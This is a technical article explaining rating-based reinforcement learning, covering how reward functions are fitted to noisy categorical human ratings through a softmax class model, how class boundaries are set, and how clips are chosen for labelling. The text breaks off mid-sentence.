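# Learning reward functions from categorical ratings: class-probability models of noisy human labels

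## What it means to learn a reward from ratings

Learning a reward from ratings is a way of teaching a computer program a task by having a person grade its behaviour. The person watches short clips and sorts each one into an ordered class, such as bad, neutral or good. An algorithm then fits a numerical measure of quality to the grades, and the program practises until it scores well on that measure.

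The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the position of its limbs, and takes an action. In the standard setting, it then receives a number called the reward. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes reward over time.

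A video game comes with a score that can serve as the reward, but most practical tasks do not, and a score is hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that only roughly fits the task often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. In practice, engineers adjust the formula, train the agent, look at the result and adjust again, as described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026).

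A person who could never write a formula for the reward can usually tell good walking from bad. But training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, which is too much for her to score every step. So she labels a small sample, and the algorithm uses her labels to learn a reward function that scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues used human labels on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

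### Clips, returns and classes

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot is learning to walk. Early in training it mostly falls over, later it shuffles, and eventually it may stride. A rater sees one clip at a time and calls it bad, neutral or good. These labels are the rating classes. With n classes, they are numbered from 0 for the lowest to n-1 for the highest, so here bad is 0, neutral is 1 and good is 2. Each clip is a segment, a short run of states and actions. Segments lasted one to two seconds in the human experiments in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method known as RbRL.

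The reward model is the function to be learned. It gives a number to each state and action, and the sum of those numbers over a segment is the segment's return:

G = r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + …

Here r(t) is the reward model's output at step t, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later steps count for less. White and colleagues then rescale the return so that the lowest in the rated data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

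R = (G − lowest G) / (highest G − lowest G)

If three clips of the robot have returns of 2, 5 and 12, their normalised returns R are 0, 0.3 and 1.

The rater grades the whole clip, while the reward model scores single steps. If the robot takes two decent strides and then falls, a label of "bad" does not identify the fall as the reason. The algorithm has to infer that from many clips, some with strides and no fall, others with a fall and no strides.

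### Why a label needs a probability model

The same person often gives one clip two different labels, so a reward model can't always match every label. This rules out a method without probability that divides the scale of returns into three bands and requires the model to put every clip in the band its label names.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how often people give the same rating when they see a clip twice. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, which is one of the easiest robot tasks to judge. They didn't tell the workers that the second hundred clips repeated the first. Half the workers chose between "good" and "bad", and on average they gave a clip the same label both times in 76.3% of cases. The other half picked a number from 0 to 10 and repeated their exact rating only 25.2%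 of the time, or 77.7% if a gap of up to two points counts as a match. The raw percentages make the gap look wider than it is, because a worker clicking at random would match half the time with two options but only about 9% of the time with eleven.

The algorithm treats each label as the outcome of a random process. For a given segment, a rating model assigns a probability Q(i) to each class i, and these probabilities depend on the segment's return. A segment with a high return should probably get "good", might get "neutral" and will rarely get "bad". The likelihood of a reward model is the probability of the collected labels under that model, and fitting selects the reward model with the highest likelihood.

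The usual device for producing the probabilities is the softmax function. It takes one score per class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the scores for one clip of the robot are 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. (In RbRL the scores depend on where R falls among the class boundaries; the formula comes in the next section.)

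Suppose the rater sees this clip three times and answers good, good, neutral. If we treat the answers as independent, their likelihood is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.24, or about 0.108. A rival reward model that leads to scores of 0, 1 and 5 gives good a probability of 0.976 and neutral only 0.018, so the likelihood of the same three answers falls to about 0.017. Its higher probability for good doesn't make up for its much lower probability for neutral. A model that gave good a probability of exactly 1 would be ruled out by the single neutral label, because its likelihood would be zero. The highest possible likelihood for these answers is about 0.148, which a model reaches by giving good a probability of two thirds and neutral one third, the same proportions in which the rater used them.

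Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to compute, so the algorithm adds up logarithms instead. The cross-entropy loss is minus the sum, over all rated segments, of the logarithm of Q for the class the person chose. In the example it is 2.22 for the first model and 4.07 for the rival, and lower is better. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains. Cross-entropy also changes smoothly as the reward model changes, so it works with gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network. Gradient descent cannot use a plain count of wrong guesses because the count is not differentiable, as lecture notes from the University of Cambridge point out.

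### Ratings and comparisons

Most work on learning rewards from people asks a different question. The rater sees two clips and says which is better, a label known as a pairwise preference. The standard model for such labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Christiano and colleagues applied to returns (they left out the discount):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B)))

This preference model is a softmax over two clips, whereas the rating model uses a softmax over classes. Its prediction depends only on the difference between the clips' returns. If clip A has a return of 2 and clip B a return of 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, and the chance is the same if the returns are −8 and −9. Elo works the same way in chess, where the predicted result depends on the gap between two players' points and not on how high both are.

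White and colleagues' main complaint about preferences is that they don't show whether either option is good. When the robot falls over in both clips, the rater can say that one fall is better than the other, but not that both are bad. Allowing ties does not help. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected human judgments of machine translations and noted in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* that a tie leaves open whether both translations are good or both are poor. White and colleagues argue that an agent trained on preferences may therefore more easily end up with a mediocre solution, and that the labels do not show how far it still is from what the person wants.

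If every attempt lasts equally long, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, so the missing level does not harm training. It can matter when a fall ends the attempt early, because the constant then determines whether staying upright gives a higher return than falling. But RbRL does not recover the constant either, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the normalised return R unchanged if all clips have the same length. Ratings do add boundaries on the scale of returns, which show where this person starts to call walking good.

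A rating depends on the rater's own standards, so two people who agree entirely on which clips are better can still disagree on how many deserve "good". Comparisons avoid this problem, which is one reason to expect them to be more consistent, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might think. Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 people rate translations on a five-point scale and 14 people compare them in pairs, with some items repeated. Agreement between raters was almost the same, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People agreed with their own earlier answers somewhat better when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Rescaling each person's ratings to a common average and spread raised agreement between raters to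 0.28, and comparisons have no equivalent correction.

It is also not settled whether people find ratings or comparisons easier. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier in some domains. The 20 participants in White and colleagues' user study found comparisons more demanding than ratings and gave fewer of them in the same time, though they rated with only two classes, the simplest possible rating task. Ratings also omit differences between clips in the same class. RbRL does not try to separate such clips, so once most of the robot's clips are "good", further labels do little to distinguish a good gait from an excellent one.

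### Where the noise comes from

Labels vary for at least four reasons:

- Uncertainty near a boundary: the robot's gait lies somewhere between neutral and good, and the rater could fairly choose either.
- Slips: the rater looks away or hits the wrong key, and the label has nothing to do with the clip.
- Differences between raters: one person calls a slow but steady walk good, and another calls it neutral.
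- Drift over time: the same person grows stricter, more generous or more tired as the session goes on.

A single noise setting does not cover every source of noise in the ratings. Uncertainty near a boundary between categories fades as the clip gets clearly better or clearly worse, but slips happen at the same rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of any preference between 5% and 95%. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a label that goes against a gap of 10 in return adds about 10 to the loss. With the 10% allowance, no single label can add more than about 3, so a few wrong key presses can distort the reward model much less.

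Raters can differ in what they base their scores on, as well as in how strict they are. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of picking three matching cards. Nearly everyone gave successes top marks. For failures, nine participants gave significant weight only to how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven only to how close its choice came to obeying the rules of the game, and 20 to both. These people had the same goal in mind but ordered the same failures differently, and adjusting for strictness cannot correct for that.

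In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but said they had not tested this. The button-pressing study does not quite test it either, because the robot's clips were identical in both halves and so showed no improvement. Workers' standards still drifted. Between the halves, the average rating shifted by more than 0.5 points on the 0–10 scale (or 0.05 for good/bad labels) for 74 of the 90 workers, and it went up for 48 of them.

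### From key presses to rating classes

Ratings of whole segments grew out of a simpler kind of feedback. In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) had people train an agent to play Tetris by signaling approval or disapproval as it played. They told trainers that they could press the "p" key (positive) or the "n" key (negative) several times to strengthen a signal, although later summaries sometimes describe the signals as binary. The agent learned to predict the trainer's signal for each state and action, and took the action with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards, on the assumption that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects of a move. In the 2009 experiments, nine trainers got their agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game, when other methods had barely begun to learn. The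 best of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

*Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. Nine people each trained an agent to play the video game Bowling for 15 minutes, and every agent matched or beat its own trainer's score. The same year, Christiano and colleagues did something similar with pairwise preferences. They asked for comparisons in a way that closely followed Wilson and colleagues' 2012 work, but scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots, with labels from real people. Preferences have since become the more popular approach, partly because they are used in training language models.

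RbRL, which White and colleagues posted in 2023 and published at the AAAI conference in March 2024, combines the two lines of work. Two of its authors, Waytowich and Lawhern, had also worked on *Deep TAMER*. RbRL takes the judgment of one behaviour at a time from TAMER, and the short clip, the return and the cross-entropy loss from the preference work. Unlike a TAMER agent, the RbRL agent maximises the return over time because, as White and colleagues point out, taking the best-looking action at each moment may not give an optimal policy in continuous control tasks such as walking.

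Others were working on absolute scores at about the same time. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier clips and their scores next to each new clip, to help people stay consistent, and lets them revise the old scores. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the RbRL rating model but replaces the human rater with an AI model that handles both images and text. Kharyal and colleagues keep the human rater and the classes but drop the class probabilities, and train the reward model only to put clips from different classes in the right order.

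## The softmax model of rating classes

RbRL turns a segment's return into class probabilities in four steps. The last two steps contain nearly all of the method's assumptions about the rater.

### From rewards to probabilities

Take the walking robot again, with its three classes of bad, neutral and good, and suppose the class boundaries cut the range of returns into equal thirds: B_0 = 0, B_1 = 1/3, B_2 = 2/3 and B_3 = 1. (RbRL computes the boundaries from the share of labels in each class, so they rarely come out this even.)

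The first two steps produce the normalised return R, as before: the algorithm sums the rewards over the clip and rescales the total. Say the result is R = 0.5. Third, the algorithm gives each class a score:

score(i) = −k (R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1))

When R lies between the two boundaries of class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the minus sign makes the score positive. The score is zero on either boundary and negative outside the class. Plotted against R, it is an upside-down parabola that peaks at the class's midpoint, m_i.

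Fourth, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

Q(i) = exp(score(i)) / (exp(score(0)) + … + exp(score(n−1)))

For the clip at R = 0.5 with k = 1, bad and good both score −0.083 and neutral scores 0.028. The exponentials are 0.920, 1.028 and 0.920, so neutral has a probability of 0.36 and the other two have 0.32 each. Although the clip is in the exact centre of the neutral band, the probability of neutral is barely above the one in three of a random guess. With k = 30 every score is 30 times as large, and the probability of neutral rises to 0.93. The table gives the probabilities at four returns, and those for the upper half of the range are the mirror image.

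| R | k = 1: bad | neutral | good | k = 30: bad | neutral | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst clip) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1/6 (midpoint of bad) | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| 1/3 (boundary) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 (midpoint of neutral) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.033 | 0.933 | 0.033 |

### What remains when the squares cancel

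The parabolas suggest a model in which each class has its own hump. The softmax removes most of that shape. Multiplying out the brackets gives

score(i) = −kR² + 2k m_i R − k B_i B_(i+1)

The first term, −kR², is the same for every class. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a softmax unchanged, so the term drops out. Each class's score is then a straight line in R with a slope of 2k m_i. Higher classes have higher midpoints and therefore steeper lines, so their scores overtake those of lower classes as the return grows.

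Subtracting the score of one class from the score of the class above it gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

log( Q(i) / Q(i−1) ) = k (B_(i+1) − B_(i−1)) (R − B_i)

At R = B_i the right-hand side is zero, so the two classes are equally likely exactly at the boundary between them, whatever k is. The lower class is more likely below the boundary, and the higher class is more likely above it. Each class is therefore the most probable one inside its own band, as White and colleagues intended.

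With only two classes, the outer boundaries are 0 and 1, and the log-odds of good against bad reduce to k(R − B_1). This is ordinary logistic regression on the normalised return, where k is the slope and B_1 is the return at which the two classes are equally likely.

With three or more classes, the factor B_(i+1) − B_(i−1) starts to matter. This is the combined width of the two classes on either side of the boundary, so the model assumes that raters separate two wide classes more sharply than two narrow ones. Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and k is 30. A clip 0.05 above the boundary between bad and neutral has odds of 1.35 to 1 in favour of neutral, while a clip 0.05 above the boundary between neutral and good has odds of 3.9 to 1 in favour of good. Some raters may behave this way, but the pattern follows from the formula and was not fitted to human labels.

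### The same curves in educational testing

Psychologists who study exams had used nearly the same formula for decades. Winsteps' *Partial Credit model*, a help page for test-analysis software, traces the idea to multiple-choice questions that give some credit for an almost-correct answer. A student's mark on each question is an ordered class (none, part or full credit), and the model gives the probability of each mark for a student of a given ability.

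In 1992, Muraki, in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, wrote the log-odds of each mark against the one below it as

a (θ − b_i)

where θ is the student's ability, b_i is the difficulty of step i, and a is a slope that can differ from one question to the next. To translate this into RbRL, put the clip in the student's place and the rater's scale in the place of the question. The return R corresponds to θ, and the class boundary B_i corresponds to the step difficulty. If all classes have the same width, 1/n, the two models are identical, with a = 2k/n.

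If the class widths differ, RbRL is no longer a partial credit model, because its slope changes from boundary to boundary, while Muraki's stays the same across all the steps of a question. It still belongs to the broader family of Bock's 1972 nominal response model, in which every category has its own multiplier on θ. Muraki showed that Bock's model describes ordered categories as long as the multipliers increase from each category to the next. The multipliers are a, 2a, 3a and so on in the partial credit model, and 2k times the class midpoints in RbRL. The midpoints also increase, so a higher return always shifts the odds towards the higher of any two classes.

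RbRL is also more restrictive than Muraki's model, because it requires its class boundaries to be in order. In Muraki's model, the steps can be out of order. If the second step is easier than the first, part credit is not the most likely mark at any ability. This happens with real exams. On one question in a national mathematics assessment of American eighth-graders, 64% of students got the lowest mark, 35% got the highest and 1% landed in between. In RbRL, every class with nonzero width is the most likely one somewhere on the scale, so the model can represent a rater who hardly ever says "neutral" only by making the neutral band very narrow.

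A class keeps some probability even when its band has zero width. RbRL gives a class a zero-width band when the rater has never used it. For example, if the middle of three classes is unused, then B_1 = B_2. At a return equal to that shared boundary, all three scores are zero, so each class gets a probability of one third, including the unused one.

### What k means

A larger k means less noise in the labels. White and colleagues describe k as modelling how noisy the labels are, and Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it a confidence index, where a high k represents a confident rater. As k approaches zero, the probability of each of the n classes approaches 1/n, and as k grows without limit, the probability of the class that contains R approaches 1.

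Changing k makes the curves steeper or flatter around their crossing points but does not move those points. Muraki illustrates the same effect for exam questions. When he lowers the slope from 1.0 to 0.7, each curve flattens and every crossing stays in place.

For three equal classes, the probability that raters call a clip at the centre of the neutral band "neutral" is 1/(1 + 2e^(−k/9)), so k can be checked against actual ratings. If raters call such a clip neutral two times in three, k should be about 12.5. With k = 1, raters are close to choosing at random, since they label even the worst clip in the data "bad" only 43% of the time.

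The reward model cannot compensate for a badly chosen k. In the Bradley-Terry model for preferences, doubling every reward doubles the gap between two clips and makes the predicted choice more certain, so the size of the learned rewards adjusts to how consistent the labels are. In RbRL, doubling every reward does not affect the predictions, because normalisation rescales the returns to between 0 and 1. The reward model can change where clips fall in that range, but k and the boundaries fix the sharpness of the curves in advance.

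Test theorists usually estimate the slope from the answers. When Muraki let it vary across 16 questions answered by 3,679 students, his measure of misfit (minus twice the log-likelihood) fell from 69,688 to 68,748, a large improvement for 16 extra parameters. In RbRL, k is instead set by hand.

As people use it, k may not measure noise at all. Rose and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 10 with simulated raters that sorted clips by their true reward without mistakes. Taken literally, the model requires a very high k for such raters. But with the original formula, k = 1 gave the best average result in four of the six combinations of task and number of classes. So k affects how well training goes, whether or not it describes the rater correctly.

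The value of k also determines how much a mistaken label adds to the loss. If someone hits the wrong key and labels the best clip in the data "bad", a model with three equal classes and k = 30 gives that label a probability of about two in a billion, which adds 20 to the loss. With k = 1, the probability is 0.22 and the label adds 1.5. Neither value fits a careful rater who occasionally presses the wrong key, because a k high enough to match the careful labels gives the mistake almost no probability.

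### How a label moves the return

During fitting, each label pushes the return of its clip up or down. The size of the push is the derivative of log Q(c) with respect to R, where c is the class the rater chose. (The calculation holds the boundaries and the normalisation fixed.) The logarithm of a softmax is the chosen class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, so its derivative is the slope of the chosen score minus the average slope of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The slope of score j is 2k(m_j − R). The R's cancel, leaving

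d log Q(c) / dR = 2k (m_c − m̄)

where m̄ = Q(0) m_0 + … + Q(n−1) m_(n−1) is the average midpoint the model expects. If the rater picks a class whose midpoint is above that expectation, the return goes up. If the midpoint is below it, the return goes down.

For the clip at R = 0.5, the expected midpoint is 0.5. A "neutral" label has the same midpoint, so it does not push the return up or down. A "good" label, whose midpoint is 5/6, pushes the return up with a strength of 0.67 when k = 1 and 20 when k = 30.

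If the clip moves to 5/6, the centre of the good band, and the rater calls it good again, the push with k = 30 drops from 20 to about 0.7, because the model already gives this label a high probability. With k = 1 the push only drops from 0.67 to 0.57, and at the very top of the range it is still 0.53. So at a low k, labels keep pushing good clips up and bad clips down long after the clips have reached the right band. This may partly explain why k = 1 can work well with raters who make no errors, since the labels keep spreading the returns apart when they would have stopped doing so at a higher k. No one has tested that explanation directly.

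### Where each class is most likely

White and colleagues state that a class's probability is highest when the return is at the class's midpoint and falls steadily as the return moves away in either direction. This is easy to check from the gradient, which must be zero at any peak inside the range, so m̄ = m_c there.

The expected midpoint m̄ rises with R, because its slope is 2k times the variance of the midpoints under Q, which is always positive. Since m̄ is an average over all the classes and every class has nonzero probability, it always lies strictly between the lowest and highest midpoints. For class 0, m_0 − m̄ is therefore always negative, so the probability of this lowest class falls across the whole range and peaks at R = 0. By the same argument, the probability of the top class peaks at R = 1.

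The claim is therefore false for the two end classes at any value of k. With three equal classes and k = 1, "bad" has a probability of 0.43 at R = 0 and 0.39 at its midpoint. With the five equal classes and k = 30 in White and colleagues' illustration, the lowest class has a probability of 0.92 at R = 0 and 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1.

The score does peak at the midpoint, as they argue, but a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. As a clip in the three-class example drops from 1/6 to 0, the score for bad falls by 0.03, the score for neutral by 0.14, and the score for good by 0.25. Because the score for bad falls the least, its probability rises. Muraki had warned that the peak of a middle category is hard to interpret because it depends on the probabilities of all the other categories.

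The formula is better than its description in this respect. A rater should be more certain that the worst clip in the data is bad than that a typical bad clip is. A model that peaked at the midpoint would predict that she is less certain.

For inner classes, the claim holds exactly if the classes on either side are mirror images of each other. The neutral class among three equal ones peaks at 0.5, as stated. Without that symmetry, the peak falls on the midpoint only by coincidence. The shift can be too small to see on a plot. In the five-class illustration, the second class has its midpoint at 0.3 and peaks at about 0.298.

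When k is low, the shift can be large. With the same five equal classes and k = 1, the expected midpoint at R = 0 is 0.43, which is above the second class's midpoint of 0.3, so the probability of that class falls steadily as R rises from 0 to 1. A label of "bad" on a five-point scale then pushes a clip's R towards 0, as "very bad" does, but less strongly. Only the middle class's probability still peaks inside the range.

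The loss for a clip is lowest when its return is at the outer edge of its class, if that is an end class, or at the midpoint, if it is a symmetric middle class. At a boundary between two classes, the gradient is generally not zero. Kharyal and colleagues derive the same gradient in a different arrangement, but conclude more broadly that the loss is lowest at the midpoint of the clip's class or at one of the class's two boundaries.

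### Scoring by distance from the midpoint

Rose and colleagues proposed a different score, which measures how far the return is from the middle of the class:

score(i) = −k (R − m_i)²

They present it as a new form, and it looks simpler than the product of two brackets. The two are closely related. Writing the boundaries as m_i − w_i/2 and m_i + w_i/2, where w_i is the width of the class, gives

−k (R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1)) = −k (R − m_i)² + k w_i²/4

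The original score is the new one plus k w_i²/4. If all classes have the same width, this term is the same for each class and cancels in the softmax, so the two formulas give identical probabilities. When widths differ, the original formula favours wide classes.

Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.2, 0.75 and 1, so neutral covers more than half the range. A clip with R = 0.25 lies just inside the neutral band. With k = 30, the original formula gives neutral a probability of 0.75 and bad 0.25. The midpoint formula gives bad 0.70 and neutral 0.30, because R is closer to the middle of the bad band (0.1) than to the middle of the neutral band (0.475). Changing k would change the gap between the two probabilities but not which class is most likely under each formula.

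In the midpoint version, two neighbouring classes are equally likely halfway between their midpoints. In the original, this crossing is at the boundary between the classes, and the midpoint version moves it into the wider class by a quarter of the difference in widths. In this example, the neutral band shrinks from 0.2–0.75 to about 0.29–0.68. The formula still uses the B_i, but they no longer mark where the most likely class changes.

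The midpoint formula undoes part of RbRL's design. White and colleagues place the boundaries so that each band contains as many clips as the rater assigned to that class. If 100 clips are spread evenly over the range and the rater called 55 of them neutral, the original formula makes neutral the most likely class for 55 clips, while the midpoint formula does so for about 39.

The expression −k(R − m_i)² is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a normal curve centred on m_i with a standard deviation of 1/√(2k). The midpoint formula is therefore what Bayes' rule gives if the returns of the clips in each class are normally distributed around its midpoint and all classes are equally common. The bonus in the original formula is equivalent to keeping these distributions but assuming that wider classes are more common. In the example, with k = 30, the prior probability of neutral is about seven times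 that of bad. The value of k also sets how widely returns vary within a class. At k = 30 the standard deviation is 0.13 of the range of returns, and at k = 1 it is 0.71, more than twice the width of a class when there are three equal ones.

The claim about peaks is still false with the midpoint formula. Its scores have the same slopes as those of the original formula, so the gradient is again 2k(m_c − m̄), and the end classes still peak at 0 and 1.

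Rose and colleagues tested both formulas on three simulated robots (a two-legged walker, a four-legged one and a running cheetah), with two and six classes and the five values of k. The original performed better in 17 of the 30 settings and the midpoint version in 13. With the best k for each formula, the original performed better in four of the six combinations of robot and number of classes, but most of the gaps were no larger than the reported errors. The midpoint version's biggest lead was on the four-legged robot with six classes, where it scored 615 against 478, with errors of 164 and 138.

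In a separate test on the cheetah, Rose and colleagues varied how strict the simulated rater was and judged the midpoint version more stable than the original. They describe the study as work in progress, and it used no human labels. Based on these results, the formulas work about equally well for training, but the original has the advantage that its boundaries can be interpreted literally.

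## Setting boundaries and fitting the softmax model

The softmax formula needs class boundaries to produce probabilities. RbRL computes these boundaries from the number of labels in each class, rather than getting them from the rater or learning them by gradient descent.

### Matching the counts

The algorithm sorts the rated clips by predicted return and cuts the sorted list so that each class holds as many clips as the rater put there. Suppose ten clips have these normalised returns:

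0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.90, 1.0

The rater called three clips bad, five neutral and two good. The first cut therefore falls between the third and fourth clips, and B_1 is halfway between their returns, at 0.20. The second cut falls between the eighth and ninth clips, so B_2 is 0.75. In general,

B_i = (R_(N_i) + R_(N_i + 1)) / 2

where R_(j) is the j-th lowest normalised return and N_i is the number of clips the rater placed below class i. The outer boundaries stay at 0 and 1. White and colleagues chose this rule because people use the classes in very different proportions, and they wanted the model's proportions to follow the rater's.

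The ratings affect the boundaries only through the number of clips in each class. If the rater had called the worst of the ten clips good and the best one bad, the counts would still be three, five and two, and the boundaries would not move. The swap would affect only the cross-entropy loss, which would rise by 1.55k, or 46.5 when k = 30. Even before training, when the reward network's random weights put the clips in an arbitrary order, the boundaries match the counts as well as they do afterwards. Putting the right number of clips in each class is therefore not evidence that a reward model fits well.

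Once the clips are in the right order, the rule keeps the upper cut between the best neutral clip and the worst good one, even if the robot improves and the next fifty clips are all good.

### Empty classes, lopsided errors and extreme returns

Early in training, the unused class is usually the top one. Its zero-width band is the single point R = 1, and the best clip so far always has this value. At that point, the formula gives "neutral" and "good" equal probability. If the rater called this clip neutral, the label adds at least 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the loss, however well the reward model fits. The gradient also pushes the clip's return down for reasons unrelated to the clip.

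A rater's mistakes do more damage when most of them go in the same direction. If she calls one neutral clip good and one good clip neutral, the counts and boundaries stay the same. But if she mislabels the clips at 0.30 and 0.35 as good, the counts become three, three and four, and B_2 drops from 0.75 to 0.475. The clip at 0.55, which she correctly called neutral, is now in the good band. With k = 30, the probability of its correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.14.

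Even random labeling errors can have this effect when the classes differ in size. Suppose that of 1,000 clips, 800 deserve "bad", 150 "neutral" and 50 "good", and that the rater picks a class at random 10% of the time. On average, she will label about 753 clips "bad", 168 "neutral" and 78 "good". The "good" class is now more than half again as large, so its boundary moves down.

Normalisation makes the model sensitive to extreme returns. Suppose the ten clips had raw returns from 0 to 10, and an eleventh clip, also rated good, has a return of 40, perhaps because the robot did something exceptional or because the reward network gave a wild output for a posture it had rarely seen. All the old normalised returns shrink to a quarter of their size. Each old clip stays in the same order and band, but the lower bands are now much narrower, and the model separates narrow classes less sharply. With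 k = 30, the odds that the third clip is bad rather than neutral fall from 9.5:1 to 1.15:1. The log-odds at that boundary shrink sixteenfold, which is equivalent to lowering k from 30 to about 1.9 there. A fixed k therefore represents a fixed amount of noise only if the range of returns also stays fixed.

### The training loop

The boundaries are one step in a cycle that repeats throughout training:

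1. The agent acts in the simulator, and the algorithm stores every step.
2. At set intervals, the algorithm cuts candidate clips from the stored steps and picks those on which several reward models disagree most.
3. The rater labels these clips.
4. The algorithm recalculates the returns of the rated clips, normalises them and resets the boundaries.
5. It takes gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss, repeating step 4 as the reward model changes.
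6. It trains the policy with the new reward model, and the cycle starts again.

Many implementations also recalculate the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward model. Kharyal and colleagues do this because the agent would otherwise learn from a mixture of old and new rewards.

In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues trained agents for 4 million steps and used clips of 50 steps. They gave a two-legged walker 1,000 labels and updated its reward model every 20,000 steps. A four-legged robot received 2,000 labels, with an update every 30,000 steps. The walker's rated clips therefore covered at most 50,000 steps, or 1.25% of its experience.

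The human raters had 30 minutes each, enough for about 420 labels at the average pace of 14 ratings a minute. Training continued after the rater left, up to the same 4 million steps, so the reward model had to score any behavior the agent learned later without labels for it.

### Choosing which clips to show

The disagreement in step 2 comes from an ensemble, a handful of reward networks trained on the same labels from different random initializations. The networks should agree where the labels determine the reward, so disagreement suggests that the labels leave the reward uncertain and that a new label there should be more useful.

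RbRL takes this idea from preference learning. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, describes the original version, which draws a batch of clip pairs at random, has each network predict which clip the rater will prefer, and keeps the pairs where the predictions vary most. White and colleagues instead had each network predict the reward of a single clip, and chose the clips whose predicted rewards had the largest standard deviation across the ensemble.

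Variation in a preference prediction means that the networks predict different answers, because the prediction is a probability. After this change, the networks can vary in reward while predicting the same rating. With boundaries at one third and two thirds, suppose two networks put clip A at 0.70 and 1.0, and clip B at 0.60 and 0.72. The standard deviation is larger for A, but both networks predict that the rater will call A good. For B, one predicts neutral and the other good, so B's label would do more to decide between them. Raw rewards have a further problem, because the rating loss does not fix their scale. Two networks can give the same normalised returns while one gives rewards twice as large as the other. Measuring the variation in Q(i) would avoid both problems.

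Most of the evidence that selecting queries by disagreement helps comes from preference learning. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted the method on the grounds that it had reliably produced the best policies of the methods in *B-Pref*. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), it beat random selection on a simulated cheetah when training began with 25, 50 or 100 comparisons, though each setting had only three runs. It helped most with 50. The suggested explanation is that 25 comparisons are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model even with random selection.

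More recent results make the choice look less important. *LEMUR* (2026) compared random selection with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, and found only a modest gain from the latter. How much behaviour each query covered mattered more. Kharyal and colleagues used a simple rule that ignored uncertainty. They took a third of the clips from the 30% of recent attempts with the highest predicted returns, and the rest from the other 70%. Combined with a schedule that collected more labels early on, this rule brought small improvements, but in two of three tasks their method did about as well without either. Random selection looks like a reasonable starting point for a rating study, especially for the first few dozen labels.

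### Why the classes come out unbalanced

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and a robot that moves its joints at random falls over, so the first batches of labels are nearly all "bad". Rose and colleagues attribute the imbalance to this early random policy, and their own training runs begin with a 32,000-step exploration phase. Later in training, the imbalance can reverse. White and colleagues list as a limitation of RbRL that long training may not help the reward model, because the ratings it collects can become very unequal.

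The eight human participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study could choose how many classes to use, and some used a class for only one clip. Under the count-matching rule, the band of such a class depends on a single label and the returns of the two neighboring clips.

As an example of imbalance, suppose 100 clips have evenly spread returns, and 95 are bad, four neutral and one good. The boundaries are then at about 0.95 and 0.99. With k = 1, the model gives the best clip a 34% chance of being rated "good" and a 32% chance of "bad". The reward model can improve on this by bunching the bad clips near 0, which widens the other two bands. But this erases the differences between bad clips when the agent most needs to learn which falls came closest to walking.

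Training in small batches makes matters worse. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* defines the normalisation over all the rated clips, but some implementations normalise and set the boundaries within each batch. ERL-VLM, the method in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, works this way. When "bad" dominates, many batches contain nothing else. Normalisation still stretches such a batch from 0 to 1, and the probability of "bad" with three classes becomes

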